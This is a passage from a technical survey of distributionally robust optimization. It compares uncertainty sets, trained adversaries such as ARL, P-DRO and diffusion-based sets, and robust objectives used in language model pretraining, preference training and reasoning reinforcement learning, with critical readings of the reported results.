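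The expected squared MMD between a sample and $P$ is at most $1/n$ in any dimension, so a kernel ball can contain $P$ at a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, whereas a Wasserstein ball generally needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (2019) develops the link between such sets and generalization. But this kernel's fixed width would make it useless for images. Two digits 10 units apart have a similarity of $e^{-50}$, so all changes of that size look equally large. A wider kernel would distinguish between them, but only by pixel distance.

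Data-geometry sets replace straight-line distance with distance along the data. Suppose that the data lie on a horseshoe whose ends are 1 unit apart across the gap and 10 units apart along the curve. The transport cost between the ends is then 10 instead of 1, because the shorter path crosses a region where no data occur. Liu and others propose such a set in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, using a graph that links each training point to its nearest neighbours and lets probability move only along the links. This keeps the adversary away from impossible inputs, but the mass always ends on training points, so the set is support-preserving and cannot include digits on grey backgrounds if every training digit has a black one.

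### Knowing which changes keep the label

For adversarial perturbations, researchers can choose a cost that matches the attack and measure the result. Natural shifts don't come with a matching cost, and recent evidence doesn't settle which cost to use. In the house-price test from *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, a Wasserstein ball did only slightly better than ERM. Wen and Yang argue that the usual relaxations of Wasserstein sets include many distributions that don't fit the data, which makes models too cautious on average. They use generative models instead, which changes the form of the set as well as the distance.

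All these costs share a circularity. A good cost is low for changes that preserve the correct label and high for changes that alter it, but a developer who could specify this for every change would already know much of what the classifier is supposed to learn. If the only expected change is a grey background, adding images with grey backgrounds to the training data is simpler than designing a cost under which an adversary might find them.

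The circularity is only partial, because a developer can know that backgrounds are irrelevant without being able to write a program that recognizes an 8. The adversary can then search for the most harmful background, which random alterations may miss. Volpi and colleagues also found gains on three unseen collections, which shows that a cost learned from one dataset can help with another even when nobody has specified which changes matter. I expect this to work best when the features come from data varied enough to show the relevant changes.

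A developer can check some of the assumptions behind a transport cost by asking people to label a sample of the altered training images. If their labels often differ from the original ones, either the penalty on transport is too small or the cost function assigns low values to changes that alter the correct label. Agreement is weaker evidence that the cost is suitable, since the changes may preserve the labels but have little to do with the next shift the model faces.

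## Adversaries that are themselves trained models

Defining an uncertainty set by a formula requires someone to decide in advance which changes count as small. Another approach trains a second model as the adversary and takes the worst case only over the distributions this model can express. If the model computes weights from inputs and labels, it has to give similar examples similar weights. The adversary in a divergence ball doesn't have this restriction, so the model's set is smaller.

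Suppose 10 of 100 film reviews share a phrase and have a loss of 2 each. Of the other 90, five have wrong labels and a loss of 6 each, and 85 have a loss of 0.2 each. An adversary that can choose any ten reviews picks the five mislabelled ones and five with the phrase, for an average loss of 4. If its weights can depend only on whether a review contains the phrase, the adversary picks the ten reviews that do, because their average loss is 2 and that of the other 90 is about 0.52. Group DRO would pick the same ten if the developer had defined them as a group, but this adversary has to learn that the phrase matters.

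### A linear adversary

The simplest version is adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. The adversary is a function $f_\psi$ with values between 0 and 1, and it gives example $i$ the weight

$$w_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}$$

The two models take turns, with the classifier lowering the weighted loss and the adversary raising it. Averaged over the data, the weighted loss is the ordinary average loss plus a second average weighted by $f_\psi$, so every example keeps at least half of its ordinary share of the weight. ARL has no radius. The main limit on the adversary is the form of $f_\psi$, and a linear function of the inputs and label worked best on the small datasets in the paper.

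Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on census incomes (Adult), law school records (LSAC) and COMPAS. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They did all the tuning on overall AUC, without group labels. The DRO columns show results for Hashimoto and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | DRO | ARL | All cases: ERM | DRO | ARL |
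|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.743 |

The paper reports no notable difference from ERM on COMPAS, but the worst group lost 0.016 there, twice what it gained on LSAC. To explain the result, the paper proposes that ARL can help a group only if the adversary can identify that group from the other data. A linear model predicted race with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. This gives the explanation some support, although high accuracy is easy to reach when most people in a dataset belong to one race.

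On Adult, the adversary gave high weights to misclassified people and to everyone in the rarer income class, even those the model classified correctly. Part of the gain may therefore come from balancing the classes, which doesn't require an adversary. Wrong labels can also hurt ARL. When the researchers flipped labels at random, ARL and DRO did about equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong, and DRO fell well behind only beyond that point.

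### A language model as the adversary

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) use a generative model as the adversary. It assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every pair of text $x$ and label $y$. Their method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), allows any parameters $\psi$ for which the KL divergence of $q_\psi$ from the data distribution $p$ is at most $\kappa$. Training directly on this min-max problem is unstable, so they make three changes.

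The classifier trains on real examples, each weighted by $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$, where $q_\psi$ is the adversary's language model and $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same model fitted to the original data. A review that is three times as probable under $q_\psi$ as under $q_{\psi_0}$ counts three times. If the classifier trained on text generated by the adversary, a poor generator would fill its training data with nonsense. Since the classifier never sees generated text, the uncertainty set is support-preserving in practice.

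The second change replaces the limit $\kappa$ with a fixed penalty $\tau$. An unrestricted adversary would then weight each example by $e^{\ell/\tau}$, as in a KL ball, and the language model has to approximate that distribution. Doing so in the usual direction of the KL divergence produces very noisy gradients, so the third change reverses the direction. The adversary minimizes

$$-\frac1Z\,\mathbb E_p\!\left[e^{\ell(x,y)/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\right],\qquad Z=\mathbb E_p\!\left[e^{\ell(x,y)/\tau}\right]$$

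with $Z$ estimated from recent minibatches. This is ordinary language model training on real text, with more weight on the examples the classifier finds hard. Michel and colleagues call the reversal a rather crude approximation, because the two directions can favour different adversaries when none fits the target exactly.

In a test with a linear classifier and two groups in a ratio of 1 to 50, the direct game diverged and left both average and worst-group accuracy at 50 per cent. With an explicit KL limit, worst-group accuracy was 58.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. The modified adversary raised worst-group accuracy to 64.3 per cent and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

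P-DRO also reuses old adversaries to choose a model without group labels. It saves the adversary from each stage of training and scores each candidate classifier by its highest weighted validation loss under any of them. If classifier A has losses of 0.3 and 0.9 under two saved adversaries and B has 0.5 and 0.6, P-DRO picks B, whose highest loss is lower. P-DRO discards adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeds $\log 10$, the divergence of a distribution spread uniformly over one tenth of the data.

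The main test of this rule is BiasedSST, a set of film review sentences with "so ," added to the start of 95 per cent of the negative sentences and 5 per cent of the positive ones. A classifier can therefore do well on average by looking for those characters. Using average accuracy to choose when to stop training gave a worst-group validation accuracy of zero. Using the saved adversaries instead raised it to 32 per cent, and using group labels would have raised it to 51 per cent.

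### Learning the weights directly

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, although the classifier uses only their ratio. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, learn the ratio itself. The adversary can then be any network that outputs a score $f_\psi(x,y)$, and the scores become weights within each minibatch:

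$$q_i=\frac{e^{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}}$$

Both networks take one gradient step at a time. The adversary raises $\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log q_i$ and the classifier lowers the weighted loss. If the adversary could choose the weights freely, the best score would be $f_\psi=\ell/\tau$, which gives the weights of a KL ball. Any difference from those weights must therefore come from the adversary's network and how it is trained.

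The method is faster than P-DRO and leaves only $\tau$ to tune. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for BiasedSST and for FDCL18, a set of 100,000 tweets that annotators labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. Each FDCL18 group combines one of these labels with the dialect an automatic classifier assigned to the tweet. Only the last method in the table uses group labels.

| Method | BiasedSST: worst group | Average | FDCL18: worst group | Average |
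|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 95.1 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 92.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
| Learned ratio | 50.7 | 86.6 | 53.5 | 76.6 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

On FDCL18, the learned ratio nearly matches group DRO. But only 5 per cent of the tweets in that dataset are hateful, and the adversary has access to the labels, so some of the gain may again come from giving rare classes more weight. Model selection explains part of P-DRO's earlier lead. When the 2021 paper used group labels to choose among finished models on FDCL18, ERM reached 34.1 per cent, the KL ball 43.1 and P-DRO 47.6. The difference between the last two is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

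The gains on images are less even. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, the learned ratio reached 73.5 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.2 for the KL ball and 68.3 for ERM. On CelebA the figures were 55.8, 43.3 and 40.3 per cent. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 85.6 and 89.2 per cent on the two datasets, so the adversary closed less than a third of the gap between ERM and group DRO on each.

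The clearest evidence that restricting the adversary to a network helps comes from a test with label noise. Michel and colleagues gave each BiasedSST label a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, which makes about 5 per cent of the labels wrong. The divergence and CVaR methods lost around 20 points of average accuracy, while the learned ratio lost about 5.

### One network that moves every input

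None of these adversaries can show the classifier an input that the training data lack. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the weights with a map $T$ that moves inputs. For a fixed model, the adversary maximizes

$$\mathbb E_P\!\left[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|x-T(x)\|^2\right]$$

Sinha and colleagues pose nearly the same problem but solve it separately for each training point. Here a single network determines how every point moves, including new points. It defines a velocity at each position and time, and $T(x)$ is where $x$ ends up after following these velocities for one unit of time. This map, called a flow, is continuous and never merges two different inputs. The adversary therefore has to move close neighbours in similar ways, a constraint in addition to the penalty on distance.

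Xu and colleagues prove that if the data distribution has a density, the best map attains the same value as the best distribution under a 2-Wasserstein penalty. If the loss is smooth and the worst distribution also has a density, the best map satisfies

$$T(x)=x+\gamma\,\nabla\ell(T(x))$$

so each point moves along the gradient at its destination. The destination is unique if $1/\gamma$ exceeds the limit on how fast the gradient changes, the same condition that makes the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues reliable. These results describe the best of all possible maps. They don't show that training a network will find it.

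In a one-dimensional example, the flow moved both training and test points, whereas the standard Wasserstein solution was defined only on the training points. The larger applications include attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers and privacy-protecting perturbations of handwritten digits. They test whether the method works on high-dimensional data, not whether its worst cases resemble natural shifts.

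### Generators limited by their own training loss

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that someone has added to real data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use the error in this task as the limit on the adversary:

$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim P_\psi}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le\epsilon$$

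Here $P_\psi$ is the distribution of the generated data and $J(\psi)$ is the generator's training loss on the original data. The generator may shift toward harmful data as long as it still models the original data well. In February 2026, Wen and Yang extended the set to other generators, such as variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it.

The constraint bounds a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction from a KL ball:

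$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\psi)\le J(\psi)+R+C$$

where $P_0$ is the original distribution and neither $R$ nor $C$ depends on $\psi$. This direction penalizes the generator for making real data improbable and lets it produce new data, so the set is support-expanding. It is also very permissive. A generator that draws 90 per cent of its output from $P_0$ and the rest from anywhere at all has a divergence of at most $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, however absurd that last tenth is. Wen and Yang credit the constraint with keeping the generated data consistent with the original data, but any such consistency must come from the network and its training, because the divergence bound doesn't ensure it.

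The method trains the adversary by sampling data from the generator and using a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, to make high-loss samples more probable. A multiplier on $J$ rises whenever $J$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The model being made robust then trains on a new batch of generated data.

Both papers prove that the gap to the worst generator shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ inner steps, and that the full procedure approaches a stationary point. The bound on the gap depends only on the constraint and the starting multiplier, not on how hard the generator is to optimize, so it seems to assume that every update finds the best generator for the current multiplier. A policy gradient on a neural network can't guarantee this.

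The main experiment forecasts carbon emissions from electricity. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, then tested on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom:

| Method | Average squared error | Error on the worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
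| ERM with added diffusion data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Generative set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Training with the generative set gave the lowest error on all 14 datasets, which contain real shifts in time and place. But adding data from a diffusion model without an adversary achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement over ERM. The method also cut the error on California in 2022 to about a quarter of ERM's, although that dataset was the closest to the training data. ERM may have had too few examples, in which case part of the gain comes from reducing overfitting. The two papers' results are identical wherever they overlap, so the second paper doesn't replicate the first.

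### An assumption without a formula

A developer can calculate whether a proposed shift lies inside a KL ball. With a trained adversary, the developer would have to know whether some setting of the adversary's parameters comes close to the shift. Wen and Yang formalize this by calling a generator $\Gamma$-expressive if it can come within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every possible test distribution. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, limited expressiveness adds at most $L\Gamma$ to the error in the worst case. However, calculating $\Gamma$ requires a list of all possible test distributions, and a developer who had that list could train on those distributions directly.

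The training procedure is also part of the assumption, because the adversary's size, learning rate and number of gradient steps each change which shifts the classifier trains against, in ways nobody can derive beforehand. Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra gradient steps between classifier updates, which should bring it closer to the true worst case. Worst-group accuracy fell, and fell further with larger adversaries. Even when both models were linear, so that any point where the game settles is a true solution, training with 100 adversary steps per classifier step failed to converge. In the 2021 experiments, a small adversary that modelled text far worse than the standard one gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7 per cent on BiasedSST, compared with 35.0 for the standard one. Changing the adversary's learning rate by a factor of ten in either direction lowered worst-group validation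 accuracy from 45 per cent to below 29.

The adversaries that helped most fell short of the true maximum, which weakens the guarantee. A trained adversary only finds a distribution with a high loss, so it gives a lower bound on the worst case. For an adversary that reweights, the dual of the KL ball gives an upper bound at the same divergence. With losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, a KL radius of 0.46 allows a worst average of 3.87. If a trained adversary with that divergence reaches only 3, the worst case over its own set is between 3 and 3.87. The gap could come from a sensible restriction on the adversary or from poor training, and we can't tell which from these numbers alone.

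### Inspecting the shifts an adversary found

With a reweighting adversary, a developer can read the examples that got the most weight. Michel and colleagues did this on BiasedSST after one epoch. The ten examples with the highest weights were all positive reviews that began with "so,", one of the two rare groups. This group made up 26 per cent of the tenth of the validation data with the highest weights, and 9 per cent of the tenth with the highest losses. Because the group is about 2.5 per cent of the data, the tenth with the highest weights contained nearly all of it, while the tenth with the highest losses contained little more than a third.

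Other types of adversary need different checks. The coefficients of a linear adversary show which features raise an example's weight. A flow pairs each input with its moved copy, so people can judge whether the original label still applies to the copy. A diffusion model provides no such pairs, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether its samples could occur, for instance by checking whether a generated electricity record shows solar power at midnight. Adversaries also change during training, so these checks should cover saved versions from several stages.

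Inspection can't reveal a shift that the adversary missed. To estimate how much it misses, a developer can plant a known weakness, as with the "so ," prefix, and see whether the adversary finds it. The developer can also freeze the finished classifier and train several new adversaries against it, some larger than the original. If one finds a plausible shift with a much higher loss, the original adversary was too weak.

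## Robust objectives in language model training

Researchers have tried worst-case objectives in three stages of language model training. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, the adversary chooses how much text comes from each source. In preference training, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers, the adversary changes or reweights those judgements. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, it gives more weight to problems that are hard for the model. Reweighting can make a model more robust to distribution shift or simply help it learn hard material sooner, and most of the experiments don't separate the two effects.

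### DoReMi and the pretraining mix

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO on a small model to choose the data for a large one. Their main test used The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mix of domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, and record the adversary's domain weights at every step.
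3. Average those weights, draw a new training set in these proportions, and train an 8-billion-parameter model on it in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the proxy's parameters $\theta$ and the domain weights $\alpha$ solve

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

where $L_i(\theta)$ and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ are the proxy's and the reference model's average losses per token on domain $i$. The difference is the excess loss, which keeps the adversary from favouring inherently unpredictable text, as in topic CVaR. The baseline is now the reference model instead of a simple word-pair model, so a domain has a high excess loss only if the reference model has learned it better than the proxy has so far. Xie and colleagues also tried using only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains, and only the reference model's, which favours the easiest.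 In these tests, with models of 280 million parameters, neither reached the average accuracy that the excess loss gave.

After each minibatch, the adversary multiplies every weight by an exponential of the excess loss $\lambda_i$, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and mixes in a small equal share for each of the $k$ domains:

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow(1-c)\,\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\eta\lambda_j}}+\frac{c}{k}$$

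The paper sets $\eta=1$ and $c=0.001$. Suppose web text and chat logs start with equal weights. The proxy's loss is 3.4 on web text and 4.9 on chat logs, while the reference model's is 2.8 on web text and 4.8 on chat logs. The excess losses are then 0.6 and 0.1, so the multipliers are 1.82 and 1.11, and the new weights are 0.62 for web text and 0.38 for chat logs. Using raw losses would give chat logs a weight of 0.82, although the proxy has little left to learn there.

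(The example assumes that the proxy never beats the reference model on a token. The algorithm sets negative differences to zero token by token, so a domain where the proxy is 0.4 better on half the tokens and 0.4 worse on the rest has an excess loss of 0.2 instead of 0.)

The reference model also introduces a bias. If the default mix contains little of some domain, the reference model may learn it poorly, and the domain then looks inherently hard and gets little weight. One remedy is to repeat the procedure, using each round's weights as the next round's default mix. On a second collection with eight domains, the first round's weights did about as well as equal weights, and the second round's matched the performance of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

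On The Pile, the new mix raised the large model's average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mix. The model trained on the new mix reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times sooner. Training the two small models took 8 per cent of the large model's training compute, and including it lowers the speedup to about 2.2 times. Loss fell on all 22 domains, even though the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent and the share of general web pages rose from 11 to 61 per cent.

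This procedure doesn't guarantee that the large model will be robust. Słowik and Bottou's result links a DRO solution to ordinary training on some mixture, but the right mixture for a small model need not be right for a large one. Xie and colleagues found signs of this when a proxy with a billion parameters produced a different mix that favoured another web collection, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it improved less. That proxy was also worse than an ordinary model of its size on every domain, so the most useful product of the robust training was the set of data proportions.

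### Later tests of data mixing

Later comparisons are less favourable to DoReMi. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) re-implements it on another collection, Dolma, and tries three mixes for the reference model. UniMax, a rule that spreads training evenly over the domains but limits how often it repeats the small ones, beat all the other baselines, whether compute or data was scarce. *Aioli* (2024) finds that existing mixing methods, including DoReMi, each do worse than equal shares on at least one dataset. It traces this to inaccurate assumptions about how a domain's share affects the losses.

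The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that methods that use a proxy also assume that the best mixes for a small model are among the best for a large one. RegMix makes the same assumption but has no adversary. It trains many tiny models on different mixes and fits a regression that predicts performance from the mix. *GEM* (2026) runs RegMix with 256 models of a million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. By the usual estimate, which multiplies parameters by tokens, this takes less than a hundredth of the compute that DoReMi's two small models used on The Pile.

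Other methods weight the data without using domains. *SampleMix* (2025) weights individual documents by quality and diversity, discards the lowest-rated ones, and reports matching its baselines with 1.4 to 2.1 times fewer steps. The results as a whole suggest that the choice of data mix matters a good deal, but they give little reason to think a worst-case objective is the best way to choose it.

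### Reweighting preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

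$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained and the reference model, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If training has doubled the probability of $y^+$ and halved that of $y^-$, then $h=\log 4$, and the loss at $\beta=1$ is $\log1.25\approx0.22$.

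*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists differences between annotators, biased selection and drift over time as ways the data can mislead. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address the case where users' preferences differ from the annotators'. Their KL version weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. Their Wasserstein version approximates the worst case over a small 2-Wasserstein ball by adding a penalty on how fast the loss changes around each example. For a simplified class of models, their bound on the error in the robust parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

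In both versions the uncertainty set covers prompts, responses and labels together, so it doesn't isolate changes in preferences. The KL version also has the usual problem that wrong labels tend to have high losses and therefore get more weight. If an annotator had reversed the choice in the example above, the loss would be $\log5\approx1.61$, and at $\lambda=1$ the reversed pair would get four times the weight of the correct one. In the largest experiments $\lambda$ was 0.005 or 0.01. As the published algorithm is written, at 0.005 a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few pairs can dominate an update. The Wasserstein version depends on a distance between texts, which is hard to define because a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse which response people prefer.

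Xu and colleagues used reward models to simulate the change in preferences. In one test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then shifted the test reward toward anger. DPO's score fell, while the scores of both robust versions stayed stable. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on pairs of objectives also scored higher with either robust version than with DPO on five test objectives, three of which were not used in training.

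The experiments at 8 billion parameters covered only the KL version, on general benchmarks. Compared with DPO, the KL version at $\lambda=0.01$ raised instruction following from 62 to 75 per cent and mathematics from 3 to 22, but lowered multistep reasoning from 44 to 36. DPO scored 8 per cent in mathematics with the 1-billion-parameter model, higher than its 3 per cent with the larger one, so the larger baseline probably trained badly. The benchmarks measure general skill more than robustness to people with other preferences.

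### New prompts and noisy labels

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want models to cope with new kinds of prompt. They use total variation balls for the reward model, for the reinforcement learning step and for DPO. In each minibatch the adversary may move up to a fraction $\rho$ of the weight, which it takes from the easiest examples and puts on the hardest. These are the DPO results for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, in per cent:

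| Radius $\rho$ | Test data like the training data | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Most values improve in the last two columns, which come from datasets that weren't used in training. Accuracy on familiar data, in the first column, rises by up to 3.6 points, more than on either new dataset. It seems likely that ordinary DPO hadn't learned all it could from the training data, and that extra weight on hard pairs helped the model learn more. A method that only traded average performance for robustness would have lowered accuracy on familiar data.

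The gains are smaller for the reward model. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, another set of comparisons, rose from 72.3 to 72.9 per cent at radius 0.2, a gain about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on reasoning and fell by 2.5 on difficult chat. The average was 61.0 per cent at radius 0.4 and 46.4 at 1.0, which is worse than guessing. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear why the robust objective should help with reasoning.

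DRO usually gives more weight to examples with high loss, but examples with wrong labels should generally get less. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) uses DRO to analyse how DPO responds to poor responses and reversed preferences, and proposes a variant meant to reduce their influence. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary change only the probability that people prefer one response to the other. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about which prompts and responses occur, but won't resolve disagreement about which response is better.

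Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer response A and the uncertainty set lets the adversary choose any figure from 60 to 80 per cent. The best robust prediction is then 60 per cent, so the model still ranks A higher but with less confidence, as with the KL ball in Hu and colleagues' classification example. If the range included 50 per cent, the robust model would predict 50 per cent and rank neither response higher.

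### Groups of annotators

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to preference data from known groups. They add the group's name to the prompt so that one model can give different groups different answers. Their algorithm draws a group in proportion to its size, then raises that group's weight according to its loss divided by its share of the data. For example, a group with 10 per cent of the data is drawn one time in ten on average, and its loss is multiplied by ten when it is drawn.

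Ramesh and colleagues tested their method with Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss in place of DPO's. The robust version lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. The same five countries appear in training and testing, so this is evidence of more even performance on known groups. Within each country, training always treated the most popular answer as the preferred one. If 55 per cent of people choose one answer and 45 per cent another, training treats the second group's view as a mistake, however much weight the country gets. They also concede that their method offers little benefit when the groups are of similar size and difficulty.

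*TPO* (2026) combines the three kinds of shift in one uncertainty set, where group shares, prompts within a group, and preferences given a prompt can each change separately. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that the form of the set, not only its radius, determines which shift a robust DPO model is protected against. It also warns that the labels themselves can be systematically wrong.

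### Hard reasoning problems

Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four solutions is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of $-0.58$.

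*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into groups by how often at least one of eight solutions was correct in recent attempts. The groups change as the model improves. An adversary raises the weight of groups with a high average loss and multiplies the advantages of their solutions by this weight. A separate method does not change the weights but generates more solutions per problem for some groups, while keeping the average at four.

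They trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight solutions was correct:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Reweighted problems | Reallocated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The paper highlights relative gains of 9 to 13 per cent from reweighting, which amount to 5 to 7 percentage points. These gains come from the best checkpoint of each run.

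The evidence suggests that the models mainly learned faster. The theory behind the second method is about reducing noise in the gradient, which is lowest when the number of solutions per problem is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. For two equally common groups with variances of 1 and 9, using two solutions per problem in the first group and six in the second gives 20 per cent less noise than using four in both. This method doesn't prepare the model for any other mix of problems, yet it improves results as much as reweighting does.

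Reweighting also can't do much for the hardest problems. If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero, and a larger weight doesn't change that. A true worst-case adversary would choose problems the model never solves, but Panaganti and colleagues report that weight moved to groups six to eight. By their definition, at least one of eight solutions is correct 60 to 90 per cent of the time in these groups, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 11 to 25 per cent for a single solution. One caption contradicts this numbering by describing the lowest group as solved.

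It is also unclear how well the adversary's loss measures difficulty. The advantages for each problem sum to zero, so when the solutions come from the current model, the rewards cancel out of the average loss as the paper defines it, leaving only a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The best evidence of robustness is a smaller test on problems grouped by category. Accuracy on the worst category rose from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent, while a simpler form of group DRO reached 37.7. Reweighting also raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of science questions, by 2 to 5 points, although the training problems were all mathematical. Neither test deliberately varies the mix of problems, so neither shows whether the advantage grows with the size of the shift.

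Objectives with no adversary can produce the same kind of reweighting. *CurveRL* (2026) mentions work that maximizes the logarithm of each problem's success rate $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a problem with a 10 per cent success rate gets five times the weight of one with 50 per cent. *CurveRL* uses its own rule to weight prompts, and reports a better balance between success on one attempt and success on several.

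A developer could distinguish faster training from greater robustness by training the ordinary model for longer. If it catches up on the hard groups, the robust objective saved time but didn't lead to a different model. A lasting advantage on the worst group, at equal average accuracy, would be better evidence of robustness, especially if that group was left out of training. DoReMi's faster training is valuable either way, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a model will perform well on unfamiliar text.

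The DoReMi, preference and reasoning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind researchers worked on DoReMi and on the KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO, and the reasoning method comes from Tencent. Large developers have therefore studied robust objectives, but this doesn't establish that any of them uses one to train a frontier model.

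## What each set assumes and how it fares on real shifts

Every uncertainty set is an assumption about how later data may differ from the training data. The table compares the main ones. The guarantees are for expected loss, usually a surrogate loss, and do not account for sampling error.

| Set | Adversary may change | Must leave alone | New inputs? | User supplies | Guarantee | Typical failure |
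|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square or KL ball | Weight of each example | The examples | No | Radius | Bound for every reweighting within the radius | Upweights wrong labels, or returns the ERM classifier |
| CVaR | Weight, up to $1/\alpha$ times | The examples | No | $\alpha$ | Bound for every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ | Worst fraction isn't a real group |
| CVaR after trimming (DORO) | Weight of the examples left | The examples | No | $\alpha$, share of bad data | Bound with an error term for bad data | Discards a real minority |
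| Covariate-shift set | Weight of each input | Labels given inputs | No | $\alpha$, smoothness | Bound for every subpopulation of inputs | Labels given inputs change |
| Known groups | Group shares | Cases within each group | No | Group labels | Bound for every mix of the groups | The change happens inside a group |
| Wasserstein ball | Position of each example | Labels, if changing them costs infinitely much | Yes | Transport cost, radius | Bound for every shift within the average cost | Distance doesn't match meaning |
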